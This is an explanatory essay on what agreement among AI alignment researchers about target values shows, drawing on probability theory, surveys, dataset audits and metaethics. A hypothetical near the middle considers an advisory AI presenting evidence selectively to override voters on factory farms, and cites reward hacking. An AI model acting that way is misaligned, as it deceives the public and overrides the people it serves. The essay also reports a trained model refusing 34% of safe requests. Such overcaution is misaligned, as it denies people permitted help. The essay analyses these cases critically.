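# What agreement among alignment researchers about target values shows

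## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on intended goals or values. Alignment researchers work in companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies. Much of their work concerns methods, but the methods presuppose target values, which are the values or outcome that an AI system should serve. Researchers often appear to agree about these values.

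Suppose ten alignment researchers read the same short description of a good outcome in which advanced AI helps humanity flourish, leaves people in charge of their own future and gives weight to the interests of animals. All ten endorse it. If a reader from outside the field with no firm opinion learns of this, how much more confident should she be that the description is correct?

How much weight to give agreement among ten alignment researchers about target values depends on who they are and how they came to their opinion. Years of thinking about the question make it less likely that all ten are wrong, but reading the same books and working in the same few organisations could lead them to agree whatever the truth is.

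### Which values, and how to instil them

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. The ten endorsements belong to the normative part. Expertise in preventing reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, does not by itself make a researcher a good judge of what the designers should want.

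The two parts affect each other. Gabriel argues against what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, for instance, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method probably suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as happiness in utilitarianism, better than theories of rights, which rule out certain acts even when they would raise the total. If so, some researchers could come to favour a target partly because their tools can express it.

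Researchers have also studied the normative part less than the technical part. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, contrast the active research on the technical problem with the relatively little attention given to the normative one. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports a similar imbalance and relays a warning that developers may assume a normative answer will follow once the technology is good enough. This matters to the reader with her ten endorsements because people can agree on an answer that few of them have examined.

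LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the division leaves out whose values count and how institutions should settle conflicts between them. A system could perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. LaCroix therefore treats alignment mainly as a problem of governance. The objection identifies a gap in descriptions like the one the ten endorsed, since "humanity flourishes" doesn't specify who decides what flourishing is or who bears the burdens. But the normative question remains, because a view about whose interests count is itself a view about values, and researchers can agree on it for good or bad reasons.

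### Four kinds of target

Dale and Saad sort the candidates for target values into four categories.

- Psychological targets are ones that a description of people's minds can specify. The usual example is what people prefer, either as things stand or as they would prefer with full information and sound reasoning.
- Procedural targets are the output of some procedure, such as the values that a popular vote would select.
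- Direct normative targets use moral concepts outright. "Act with compassion and wisdom" is one, and "maximise utility" is another.
- Indirect normative targets point to the right values without listing them, as "whatever the true moral theory says" does.

The categories overlap. The preferences people would have if they followed a rational procedure are both a psychological and a procedural target, and because preferences differ from person to person, almost any psychological target needs some procedure for combining them. Social scientists know how to measure preferences and engineers know how to train systems on them, but some preferences are sadistic. A direct normative target avoids that problem, but its concepts are hard to measure or formalise, and there is a long dispute over which target is right. An indirect target leaves that dispute to the AI system, which then has to do the moral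 theorising itself.

Researchers can endorse the same sentence with different kinds of target in mind. When they agree that "AI should serve human values", one may be thinking of what people now want, another of what they would vote for, and a third of what is good for them. Dale and Saad say that some of the field's apparent convergence on "human preferences" is merely verbal for this reason. Gabriel makes a similar point about three well-known statements of the goal, which refer to what people "really desire", to "human values" and to the user's "intentions". These sound alike but would require different things of a machine. Conversely, two researchers who name different targets may want the same behaviour from an AI system in nearly every case.

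### When an opinion is evidence

An opinion is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem, which in the case of a claim and its denial comes to:

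odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts out 50% confident that the description is correct. She judges that one of the ten researchers would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were correct and 0.4 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the researcher's endorsement raises her odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and her probability from 50% to about 67%. A more sceptical reader who used the same ratio but started at 10% would move from odds of 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The evidence is equally strong for both readers, but they end with different probabilities because they started with different ones.

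Now suppose that the researcher's employer has published principles in almost the same words, and that the researcher would have endorsed the description with probability 0.8 whether or not it was correct. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so neither reader should change their estimate, however sincere or confident the researcher is. The probability of endorsement if the description is wrong has risen from 0.4 to 0.8. Most disputes about the worth of a consensus are ultimately about that probability.

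Nobody knows the ratio exactly, but *Inductive Logic* points out that rough upper and lower bounds are often good enough. A reader who can say only that the ratio for one person's endorsement is between 1 and 2 has already ruled out a large change of mind based on that endorsement alone. The calculation also assumes that a description of a good outcome can be correct or incorrect, which some theories of morality deny.

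### When a second opinion adds something

The ratios for separate endorsements can be multiplied together only if the opinions are conditionally independent. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one gives no information about the other. If ten endorsements meet this condition and each has a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would move a reader from 50% to 99.9%.

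Two honest eyewitnesses to an accident will tend to give the same account because both saw it, so their reports are not independent in the everyday sense. But the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once an investigator knows what happened, the first witness's report doesn't help predict the second's. Two such witnesses provide better evidence than one.

Newspapers that copy the same wire report, by contrast, do not provide independent evidence. On 7 November 1918 the United Press news agency wrongly reported that the First World War was over. Several newspapers ran the story and crowds celebrated in New York, according to the Library of Congress's *reporting the great war* (2018). Suppose a New Yorker bought two papers that day that had both printed the dispatch without checking it. Even someone who knew that the war was still going on could have predicted the second headline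 from the first. The two headlines were therefore not conditionally independent, and together they gave no more evidence than one.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the general point. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by this fraction:

(probability that Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) / (probability that Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is false)

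If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no support. This can be true even if Y doesn't always agree with X. For example, a newspaper that prints only half of the agency's dispatches, chosen by the space available, adds no more support than one that prints them all.

The fraction rises above 1 when Y has some chance of catching X's mistake. An editor who telephones the War Department before going to press has that chance. So does a researcher who hears a colleague's argument, thinks of objections the colleague had missed, and finds that the argument survives them. Goldman counts this as partial conditional independence even though Y got the idea from X. He also warns against assuming that experts are independent by default, since the same third person or group very often influences people in one field.

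When people copy an opinion, their agreement adds no evidence for it, but the opinion may still be true. The war did end four days after the mistaken headlines.

Many real cases lie between the eyewitnesses and the newspapers. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an example in *The problem of dependency*. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each predict a storm for tomorrow. Both rely on weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and either friend may misreport what they heard. Alex's prediction alone raises the listener's probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's agreement then raises it to 82% if the two heard separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. The probability still rises in the shared case because a second report makes the listener more confident that the forecast did predict a storm.

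The difference grows with the number of friends. On the same assumptions, ten friends with ten separate forecasts would raise the listener's confidence above 99.9%. If all ten had heard the same forecast, they would raise it to 80%, and a thousand such friends could not raise it further, because the forecast is wrong one time in five. If the ten alignment researchers all rest their view on one influential argument, the reliability of that argument limits the reader's confidence in the same way.

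Formulas can estimate how many independent opinions a correlated group is worth, but they need information that is hard to get when people talk among themselves. Pilditch and colleagues show this by adding a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to both Alex and Jessie and is the only one the listener hears from. In their example, the standard mathematical model gives the same answer whether there was one forecast or two, unless the modeller adds the difference by hand. Alignment researchers constantly read one another's work and talk to one another, so any estimate of what their agreement is worth will have a wide range.

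### Three explanations of the same agreement

Why might the ten researchers agree? Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, notes that researchers reach consensus for many reasons, including a common enemy or a common bias, and sets out conditions under which shared knowledge is the likely reason. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argues that a consensus indicates knowledge only if shared knowledge explains it better than rival hypotheses do. Three explanations of agreement about target values are worth testing.

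One explanation is insight, meaning that the ten researchers agree because the description is correct and each of them has understood good reasons for it. Another is shared background, meaning common reading, training, culture, funding or temperament that was in place before any of them weighed the question. A group can come to share a background through selection, if the people who enter the field are those who already like a certain picture of the future. The remaining explanation is social pressure or copying. Researchers may voice the accepted view to avoid the consequences of dissenting, or adopt it because respected colleagues hold it. People can also copy without any pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes how investors who buy one after another can end up choosing one company's stock even though nearly all of them have private information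 favouring another's, because each takes the earlier purchases as a sign of what the earlier buyers knew.

These explanations can operate together, even in one person. A student might enter the field because of a persuasive book, later work out a sound argument for the book's view, and then, once employed, keep a remaining doubt quiet. Shared background can also lead people to correct views. Physicists, for example, learn from the same textbooks, which are mostly right. The reader needs to know how much of the agreement would remain without the common reading and the pressure. Counting the researchers who agree can't show this, because shared evidence, private conferring and similar training can all produce matching answers.

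She can first establish exactly what the researchers agree on, then ask what such agreement could be evidence of. Next, she can compare the explanations, calculate how much evidence correlated opinions provide, and check for shared background and for pressure or copying. Finally, she can compare the researchers with people and systems outside the field.

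## Establishing what researchers agree on

It helps to write down the claim, the group that agreed and how agreement was measured before weighing a result, because these show how much the result covers. The statement "Alignment researchers agree that AI should serve human values" leaves the group vague and gives no measure. An invented result that gives all three is "Of 200 alignment researchers who answered an email, 150 said that an AI system should obey its user even when the user is making a mistake."

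Four questions help her reach a statement of that kind:

1. Do the people who agree all have the same claim in mind?
2. Whom did the study count?
3. Did it measure what people believe, or what they use in their work?
4. Does the agreement survive cases where the agreed values conflict?

### Verbal and substantive agreement

Agreement is verbal rather than substantive when people accept the same sentence but take it to make different claims. A surveyor can check for this by asking people to restate their view without the key word, or to say what an AI system should do in a particular case. For example, two researchers who both want AI to serve "human values" agree only on the words if one thinks a chatbot should give a gambler the betting tips he asks for and the other thinks it should talk him out of betting.

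The same thing happens among people who use AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset about what users want from chatbots. Everybody seemed to want truthfulness, but users had different ideas about how to establish what is true. The paper calls this apparent agreement an "illusion of consensus".

The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* found that researchers generally agree on what value alignment is at a high level, but that their definitions are "diverse and often shallow". Some define it as making a machine's objective function (the quantity it tries to maximise) match a person's. Others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it. The reviewers looked mainly for papers that tried to define the term, so papers that mention alignment only in passing can't be the sole reason for this variety.

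People answering the same survey question may differ about target values, even when the question seems to be about something else. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) asked people attending a meeting on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, but the comments show that respondents had different outcomes in mind. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even with no humans of today's kind around. Another left out futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values. A third thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. These respondents differ over whether people must stay in charge for the future to go well, which is part of the description that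 the ten researchers endorsed.

Disagreement can also be verbal. *What is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 poll by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, found that voters were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention compared with how much suffering is at stake. Those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention than ordinary opinion would give it, which can be true at the same time.

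### What 94 alignment papers have in common

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to work out what alignment papers take values to be. They began with four influential "seed" papers:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017)
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021)
- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)
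- *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022)

They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds, ranked them by citation count, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing. They kept 94. Two of the authors read each paper and answered the same 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whose values it refers to.

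The table below gives the main results. The two right-hand columns show how well two readers of the same paper agreed, first as the percentage of answers that matched and then as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| What the paper does | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
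| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Names no specific group whose values it means | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as fixed over time | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Utility maximisation means treating a person or machine as choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical scale. Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences.

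At first sight, these figures suggest that the field has tacitly agreed on a theory in which values are preferences and the right thing to do is to satisfy them as fully as possible. Smart and colleagues conclude roughly this, but they object to the theory because they think it comes from economics and leaves out how values vary between cultures and change over time.

The way they chose the papers weakens this conclusion. All four seed papers deal with training AI systems on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the AI system is then trained to give answers with high predicted scores. Preferences and maximisation are built into this procedure, so papers that cite the seed papers would score high on both counts however much their authors disagreed about ethics. Smart and colleagues themselves say this makes the 87% figure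 unsurprising. The sample also consists of papers rather than people, so a researcher who wrote five of them counts five times and one who published nothing on the subject isn't counted.

The sample also stops in 2024, so the 82% figure can't show whether opinion has changed since then. *Position* (2026) rejects the preferences people reveal through their behaviour as a target and argues for the values they aspire to, but one paper doesn't show that opinion has shifted.

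Then there is the reliability of the readings. Smart and colleagues write that their readers agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the average of the 15 rates they list is about 70%. Even a high rate can mean less than it seems to when most papers get the same answer. Suppose two readers each answered "no definition" for 79% of the papers, but picked those papers at random. They would still agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, of them. The actual rate on this question was 75%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

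(0.751 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.25

This is close to the 0.22 in the table. The readers agreed more often than they would have by chance, but they still often disagreed about what counts as defining values.

The readers agreed least on some of the questions that matter most here. One was whether a paper takes the position that AI should follow human values, which is the closest any question came to measuring what authors believe about the target. Readers agreed on it 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.09, so the study can't show whether the papers' authors share that view.

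The readers' own views may also have affected the results. They wrote the study themselves and were critics of the field from the start. They describe their paper as a critical intervention and took their questions from anthropology, philosophy and sociology. Critics may notice assumptions that insiders miss, but where a question calls for judgement, readers who expect to find a thin idea of values may find it more often than others would. A second team with different sympathies could test this by rereading the same 94 papers. The results with the highest kappas would probably change least.

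### Using a value and believing in it

Counting the methods researchers use is a poor way to learn what they believe, as several passages quoted by Smart and colleagues show. In the fourth seed paper, OpenAI researchers said that their procedure aligned the language model GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Another OpenAI team wrote in 2023 that they did not need to settle hard philosophical questions about values before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. Both teams were choosing something they could measure, and neither says that satisfying preferences should be AI's ultimate goal.

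The phrase "helpful, honest, harmless" has a similar history. Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed it in 2021, in the second seed paper, as a definition of an aligned AI system. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes a helpful system as one that performs the task or answers the question, an honest system as accurate and truthful, and harmlessness as covering a range of less clearly defined considerations.

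In 2022 Anthropic released a dataset built around the words helpful and harmless. Paid workers talked to a language model and chose between two possible replies at a time. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic did not tell them what counted as harm. By the time Chehbouni and colleagues audited the dataset, other papers had cited it more than 1,000 times and developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

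A thousand research teams could produce those numbers without sharing a conviction about what AI should be like. For example, a researcher who has invented a new way of training on preferences and wants to show that it beats the old ones needs data that other people have used, so that the results can be compared. She would choose this dataset whether or not she thought harmlessness was the right goal. In the terms of the previous section, her choice has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives no evidence about the goal.

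To see how papers used the work, Chehbouni and colleagues read 100 of the citing papers that Google Scholar ranked most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test methods of optimising for preferences, or cited the work as background. Some researchers do adopt the phrase as a principle, and Smart and colleagues found papers of both kinds in their sample, but a citation count doesn't distinguish between them.

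The dataset also shows how much a label can differ from the value it names. Chehbouni and colleagues examined about 4,200 conversations that the workers had marked as the more harmless of a pair. In their judgment, only about 12% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a good reason or explained what was wrong with the request. In about 44%, the model failed to give a sensible answer. In the other 44% or so, the reply was harmful but the alternative was worse. Two teams that train on this data therefore share a "harmless" label that was often given to replies that were useless or only less harmful than the alternative.

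This affects what a model learns. The auditors trained a version of GPT-2, an older language model, on the helpful part alone and then on the full dataset. It refused almost nothing when trained on the helpful part alone, but with the full dataset it refused 61% of unsafe requests and 34% of safe ones. Researchers who endorsed "harmless" as a value were not endorsing the refusal of safe requests.

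Published rules for AI systems call for similar care, since they record what a company decided and not what each of its employees believes.

### Whom the surveys counted

Surveys have the advantage of asking people directly what they think. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

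One of the statements Field asked respondents to rate concerned values directly. It was that some existing or future AI systems might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and whose welfare people ought to care about. 57% agreed, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral. Field calls this a moderate consensus, but a consensus usually means very wide agreement, and 43% did not agree. The statement is also easy to accept. Respondents could agree with it even if they had only systems in the distant future in mind, thought the chance was small, or opposed any legal protection for such systems.

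The 57% figure covers AI experts in general. Only 9.3% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, the group closest to alignment researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average answer to the statement was 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The higher average probably comes from only about seven people, since all nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers fit a group of that size (4.29 is 30 divided by 7). Most of them came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Two more sceptics would have lowered the average noticeably.

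The survey also asked how familiar people were with coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect. Of all respondents, 77% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so their silence about it can't count as agreement or disagreement.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) checked the result about moral patients with a larger survey. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 6% of those who received the invitation. They asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for the groups' own sake. About 98% agreed for humans and 91% for animals. For AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel, 46% agreed and 30% disagreed.

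Support also depended on what protection would involve. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine an AI system they were confident had subjective experience. About 57% agreed that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment, but only 29% agreed that it should have some civil and political rights. Anyone who took the claim that researchers think AI welfare may matter to mean that they think AI systems should have rights would be wrong about most of the sample.

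Surveys aimed at people in AI safety have other gaps. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covers risks, timelines and how to divide resources. Of the 59 respondents who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, 43 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This suggests that many of them regard such a state as a very bad outcome, but it gives little evidence of what they would consider a good one.

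Readers of the survey also disagreed about how representative the attendees were. One commented that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Someone who helped run the survey accepted part of the criticism but replied that attendees held a wide range of views. Another commenter named five schools of thought that a fair sample should include, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

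The CaML poll shows that results can depend heavily on who is asked. CaML asked 14 selected researchers and a wider group of volunteers on a discussion forum most of the same questions. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the selected researchers averaged +1.2 and the volunteers −1.2. Either result could have been reported as the view of "alignment researchers". A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and CaML accepted that the panel was unrepresentative. The finding that 89% wanted compassion among the characteristics of AI systems also comes from volunteers, who may be unrepresentative too.

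### When the agreed values conflict

Nearly everyone in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted to protect human welfare, and nearly everyone wanted to protect animal welfare. But respondents were asked about each group separately, not about what to do when protecting one would leave the other worse off.

The ten researchers' description has the same gap, since it includes both keeping people in charge and giving weight to animals' interests. Suppose most voters in a country want to keep factory farms because they keep meat cheap, and an AI system that advises the government could get the farms closed by presenting the evidence selectively. One of the ten may say that the system must inform the voters honestly and accept their decision, while another may say that the suffering is so great that the system should get the farms closed anyway, even though both sincerely endorsed the description.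 Asking the researchers about cases like this one would show what they agree on.

"Helpful" and "harmless" also conflict. Most people would want an AI system to refuse to explain how to kill someone, even though answering would be helpful in the narrow sense. A question about what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous is harder, because it could come from a worried parent or from someone planning to take that dose. Researchers who agree that an AI system should be helpful and harmless can still disagree about how it should respond.

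Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that even agreement that works well today may overstate how far people share values. They are writing about people in general, but the argument also applies to researchers. People with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any goal. A monk, an athlete and a banker can all want good health for different reasons, so their agreement on health reveals little about what they want it for.

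Their main example compares two theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter in themselves, and the preference-satisfaction theory holds that only getting what one wants does. Health isn't good in itself under either theory, but both give reasons to promote it, because sick people usually feel worse and get less of what they want. With the limited means available now, the two theories support many of the same improvements.

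The invented scores below show what could happen as technology improves. Each column uses its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Life | Score for pleasure | Score for satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life today | 10 | 10 |
| The same life with better health | 15 | 15 |
| A life optimised for pleasure | 100 | 5 |
| A life optimised for satisfied preferences | 30 | 100 |

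Given a choice between an ordinary life today and the same life with better health, a hedonist and a preference theorist would both choose better health. A survey that asked only about this choice would find complete agreement. But if AI made two other kinds of life possible, the same two theories would lead them to disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a life optimised for pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with few meaningful preferences left. The hedonist would rate this life highest, while the preference theorist would rate it below an ordinary life today. A life optimised for satisfied preferences might instead be full of difficult projects that the person cares about and completes, with many unpleasant hours. The hedonist would think this life somewhat better than an ordinary life today, but far short of the value it could have had.

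Another argument is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people who set out from the same spot. They will still be close together after 10 metres, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by just 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination. Whether something would do so in ethics is a separate question, which their closeness after 10 metres can't settle. Researchers who read the same books as students and have thought about target values for a few months each may agree mainly because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

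One can reply that agreement about the next step is still real agreement. When the hedonist and the preference theorist say that curing malaria would be good, they want the same people to recover and would make the same decision about a vaccine, so they share more than a word. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves allow that the point where two outlooks run out of shared priorities could be "very far from the world today". Someone deciding how a medical chatbot should behave this year doesn't need to know which theory of a good life is right.

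How far the reply applies depends on what the AI system can do and whether people can correct it later. Dale and Saad suggest that the right target may differ between a personal assistant that can affect only its owner and a system that can shape humanity's whole future. If researchers agree that the assistant should look after its owner's health, a developer can act on that and revise the goal when the owner complains. A powerful system that nobody can revise could eventually have to choose between the last two lives in the table, and agreement about health would not help its designers decide which it should choose.

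## Deciding what agreement about values could be evidence of

To estimate a likelihood ratio for the ten endorsements, the reader needs some idea of what would make a description of a good outcome correct. Philosophers disagree about this question, which belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true.

### What "correct" could mean

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, illustrates it with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. The claim would be false if Hitler had valued peace and human rights, but given what he did value, realists think it is true whatever anyone thinks about it, now or after reflection. Likewise, realists think that if animals' interests matter, they would still matter if all ten researchers denied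 it.

For a moral realist, alignment researchers' endorsements of target values are evidence that those values are correct only if the researchers have some reliable access to moral truth. Without it, they would be just as likely to endorse the values if the values were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

According to a stance-dependent view, moral truth is determined by people's attitudes, often the ones they would hold after reflection. People can still be wrong on this view. A cook who thinks it is fine to boil lobsters alive because they feel nothing is mistaken by her own standards if she would change her mind on learning that they feel pain. Agreement among the ten researchers is then evidence of what people like them would endorse after reflection, and it is better evidence if they have already done much of the reflecting. But a reader who starts from religious commitments that none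 of them shares could reflect just as carefully and reach a different view.

Correctness could also mean fair acceptance by the people affected. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the true moral theory. Dale and Saad list related targets, such as acting in ways that no one can reasonably reject. Ten researchers can't make values correct in this sense by agreeing among themselves, just as ten engineers can't consent to a dam on behalf of the villagers whose valley it would flood. But if the engineers have spent a year talking to the villagers, their prediction that the villagers would accept a certain offer deserves some weight as evidence. Researchers who have consulted widely could make similar predictions about the public, although someone would still have to decide how to represent animals, which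 can't accept or reject principles.

Finally, some philosophers think there are no moral truths. If they are right, the endorsements show only that ten people share an attitude. This may help the reader predict what sort of AI systems those people will try to build, but it can't make their values more likely to be correct, since there would be no correct values.

### Moral convergence as evidence of truth

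Realists need a reason to think that people can detect moral truths. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, finds one in history. He argues that societies all over the world have moved towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Many past societies accepted slavery, which every country has now outlawed. By modern standards, no country was a real democracy in 1800, and about half are today.

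Huemer compares this with the history of science. An ancient Egyptian account described the Earth as the offspring of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois told of a muskrat piling mud on a turtle's back. Today astronomers in Egypt, Japan, France and Venezuela agree about how the Earth formed. If there is a truth that people can slowly discover, societies that start with different beliefs should tend to converge on it, and Huemer thinks they have done so in ethics.

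Huemer's explanation doesn't require anyone to have extraordinary insight. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice a moral error. John Locke, for example, argued in the 17th century that it was wrong to persecute people of other religions, but he refused to extend toleration to atheists. Huemer thinks tolerating atheists was too far from the norms of Locke's society for Locke to accept. Once toleration of other religions was normal, reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer argues that reformers tend to succeed because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to hold influential positions.

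Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, replies that liberal values would probably have spread even if there were no moral truths. Most people in an oppressive society dislike being abused and resist when they can. As societies become safer and richer, people become less used to violence and find it easier to empathise with strangers. If self-interest and empathy would have produced the same trend anyway, the trend is about equally likely with or without moral truths, which means its likelihood ratio is about 1. Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither moral realism nor its denial.

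Huemer's best point against explanations of this kind is that attitudes changed on many issues at once, including slavery, torture, war and votes for women. It would be a large coincidence if each change had a separate cause that had nothing to do with morality. But Cofnas's explanation doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because slaves, colonised peoples and women all had an interest in better treatment. It is less convincing for animals, because they can't campaign for themselves and the explanation has to rest on empathy alone.

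The trend may be less impressive than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay that people who got their values from the modern world will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be more authoritarian, and people who held them might see their own history as progress. The trend also has exceptions. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. And in surveys of 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, values concerning tolerance and self-expression diverged, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

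Even if Huemer is right, his argument gives limited support to the ten researchers. It concerns societies that started with different beliefs and took centuries to converge. The researchers grew up after most of that convergence, so when they endorse human equality they may be repeating what they learned at school. A reader who finds Huemer convincing already has the history as a reason to believe in equality, and the agreement of ten people shaped by that history adds little to it.

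### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Dale and Saad give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason for your belief, because the pill would have worked equally well if the belief were false. The belief can still be true, and in fact one species of baobab is native to Australia. If ten people had taken the pill, their agreement wouldn't be a good reason for the belief either.

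Street argues that natural selection has affected people's values in much the same way. People in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have walked off cliffs or attacked their young, and so left few descendants. Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than whole moral judgements. Culture and reflection then build on these tendencies.

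A realist has to explain how this influence relates to moral truth, and Street thinks that neither answer works. If there is no relation, people's values could match the truth only by luck. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The alternative is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street rejects this as bad science, because parents who cared for their children would have left more descendants whether or not it was true that they ought to care.

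She concludes that realism is wrong, not that morality is an illusion. If people's attitudes determine what is morally true, evolution shaped the truth by shaping those attitudes, and people don't need luck to get it right. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners could show that everyone is wrong about them, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are.

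Even on a stance-dependent view, a person's beliefs about values can be false. In another of Dale and Saad's examples, a person thinks wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she had full information and reflected on it, partly because of facts about how people evolved. Her belief is then false by the standard her own attitudes set. Researchers who agree before reflecting in this way could all be wrong in the same way.

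Philosophers have answered Street in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts, which Street dismisses as bad science, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 handout for a philosophy course, describes the common response that her argument proves too much. Natural selection presumably also shaped people's sense of what is a good reason to believe something. If its influence discredits moral judgements, it seems to discredit judgements about evidence as well, including those needed to assess Street's argument.

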